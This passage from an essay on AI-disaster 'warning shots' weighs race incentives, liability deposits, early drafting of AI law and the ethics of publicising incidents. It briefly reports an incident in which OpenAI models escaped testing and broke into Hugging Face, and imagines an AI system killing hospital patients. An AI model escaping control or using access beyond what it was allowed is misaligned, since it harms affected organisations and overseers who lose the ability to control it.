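Tan makes an exception for penalties that fall only on whoever goes first, because these don't cancel out. In the example, a $200 billion penalty for deploying unsafe AI would have an expected cost of $100 billion, more than the $90 billion advantage. Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that fully correcting the incentive would take a penalty of twice D, and concedes that no one could deposit that much if the harm were global ruin. Smaller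 deposits would still help, as would an agreement to share the prize.

The model therefore doesn't rule out that a disaster would lead to a useful law. Tan claims that fear alone won't restrain the rivals, and that a warning matters only if it leads governments to change what the rivals stand to gain or lose. A liability law would also have to bind both rivals, because an American law that held back only American developers would leave the prize to China.

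### Where the model could fail

The size of the disaster cancels out only if each rival is certain that the other will deploy if it doesn't. A small amount of trust is enough to make the size matter again. Suppose each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other would also hold back, in which case neither loses anything. Before the warning, the expected result is −$450 billion for waiting and −$410 billion for going first, so the rivals still go first. After the warning, it is −$900 billion for waiting and −$910 billion for going first, so they wait.

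Tan acknowledges a related result from researchers at RAND, a policy institute, who found that rivals can settle into cooperation if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan responds that their model describes rivals who have not yet started to race. Whether the United States and China have started racing is a political question that can't be resolved with algebra.

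A warning disaster would probably also lower people's estimate of π, the chance that AGI is safe, and π does not cancel out. In the example, though, the estimate would have to fall from 50 per cent to below 5 per cent before going first was no longer worthwhile. With a larger prize it would have to fall further, so this problem weakens Tan's conclusion less.

The assumption that both rivals suffer equally suits human extinction better than any disaster that people would survive to learn from. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to pay for its own investigation, an expense its competitors did not have. A company whose model shut down a hospital would face lawsuits and lose customers. Because those costs fall mainly on the company responsible, they can deter it. The winner may not take everything either, since no AI developer's lead has so far shut out its competitors.

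### What people would learn from a disaster

A disaster can also fail to produce the right law because people draw the wrong lesson from it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions under which a smaller disaster would lead to action against a larger one. Two of them are that people blame AI for the smaller disaster and that they respond by wanting less AI development. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help might meet neither condition. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. Governments would also want AI to help find a vaccine. After a large cyberattack, they might buy more AI to defend themselves.

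In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system killing several thousand patients in intensive care. In her scenario, one hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have made up their minds or lost interest. These patients would be concentrated victims, but their deaths would do little to advance AI regulation if few people connected them with AI.

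Pessimists usually cite COVID-19 as evidence. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, points out that even a pandemic did not lead governments to prepare adequately for the next one. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies that the public never blamed an American laboratory for COVID-19. It argues that if the press had been able to blame a technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths, the government would have nearly shut down AI research and also done some counterproductive things. In both arguments, the response depends heavily on whether people know whom to blame, which fits Coffee's point about villains.

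An alarming event can also lead lawmakers to speed up a technology instead of regulating it. *Warning shots* recounts that when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". But the public was frightened, and less than ten months later the United States had a law creating NASA. Sputnik hurt nobody, so the law is another one passed without victims, but it was meant to help America win a race. If a Chinese AI system did something alarming, Congress might well respond by funding faster American development.

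### Drafting before the disaster

Lawmakers in a hurry tend to adopt whatever is ready, as they did with Levitt's proposals after Enron, so anyone who cares what an AI law contains has a reason to draft it early. That includes sceptics, because if they have no proposal when a disaster happens, Congress will choose among their opponents' proposals. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that people in AI safety have neglected this work, especially for ambiguous incidents, where the public will need help understanding what happened.

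A proposal can be ready when a disaster strikes and still be bad. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It gave the government surveillance powers, some of which officials had sought for years and Congress had previously refused. Congress set an expiry date for 16 of its provisions so that it could reconsider them calmly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date gives critics another chance to oppose the powers, but by then agencies rely on them and will defend them.

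Drafting early allows time to test a proposal against past incidents. A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, for instance, might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff received a warning 12 days earlier and decided not to stop the test. A rule about who must act on such a warning, and how quickly, would have addressed that mistake more directly. Congress is more likely to notice a gap like this in a quiet year than in the weeks after a disaster, when opponents are afraid to criticise any bill.

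### The ethics of using incidents

Elmore objects to how colleagues talk about warning disasters, writing, "I will never hope for a disaster." She finds such hopes callous and thinks they distract campaigners from preventing the harm. One reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, which is easier to defend because opportunities can arise without anyone being hurt, as one did for the ozone treaty.

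Allowing small disasters to happen because they might bring good laws would be a mistake, even for somebody who cares only about the total number of lives saved. The deaths would be certain, but the law might never pass. East Palestine's residents, for example, have waited almost four years for a rail safety law.

Publicising an incident that has already happened is different, but it can still be wrong. Campaigners who benefit from alarm have a reason to exaggerate. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether it would lead to regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also called it a warning shot, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, which adds that the damage appears to have been limited. The writer Gwern, quoted by another of Elmore's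 readers, objects that "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. People can disagree about whether the same incident was a narrow escape or a harmless bug that engineers have since fixed.

Campaigners can also use victims for purposes other than the victims' own. Enron's employees told Congress about their lost pensions, but the law Congress passed was mostly about auditors. Some of the employees may still have been glad to help.

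Campaigners who say nothing about an incident help the company involved, because they leave it to explain what happened. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face break-in "doubles as an advertisement", since it described models so capable that they had escaped. Many victims also want publicity, and forbidding campaigners to mention a death would also silence the parents who chose to speak about it.

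Campaigners can meet most of these objections if they describe the harm accurately, ask the people who suffered it for permission to use their story, and propose something that would have made the harm less likely. Supporters of the 2002 campaign finance law cited Enron, but the law would not have made that scandal less likely. Megan Garcia's campaign for California's chatbot law meets all three conditions. She chose to tell her son's story herself, and the law requires companies to watch for signs of suicidal thinking in conversations like his.
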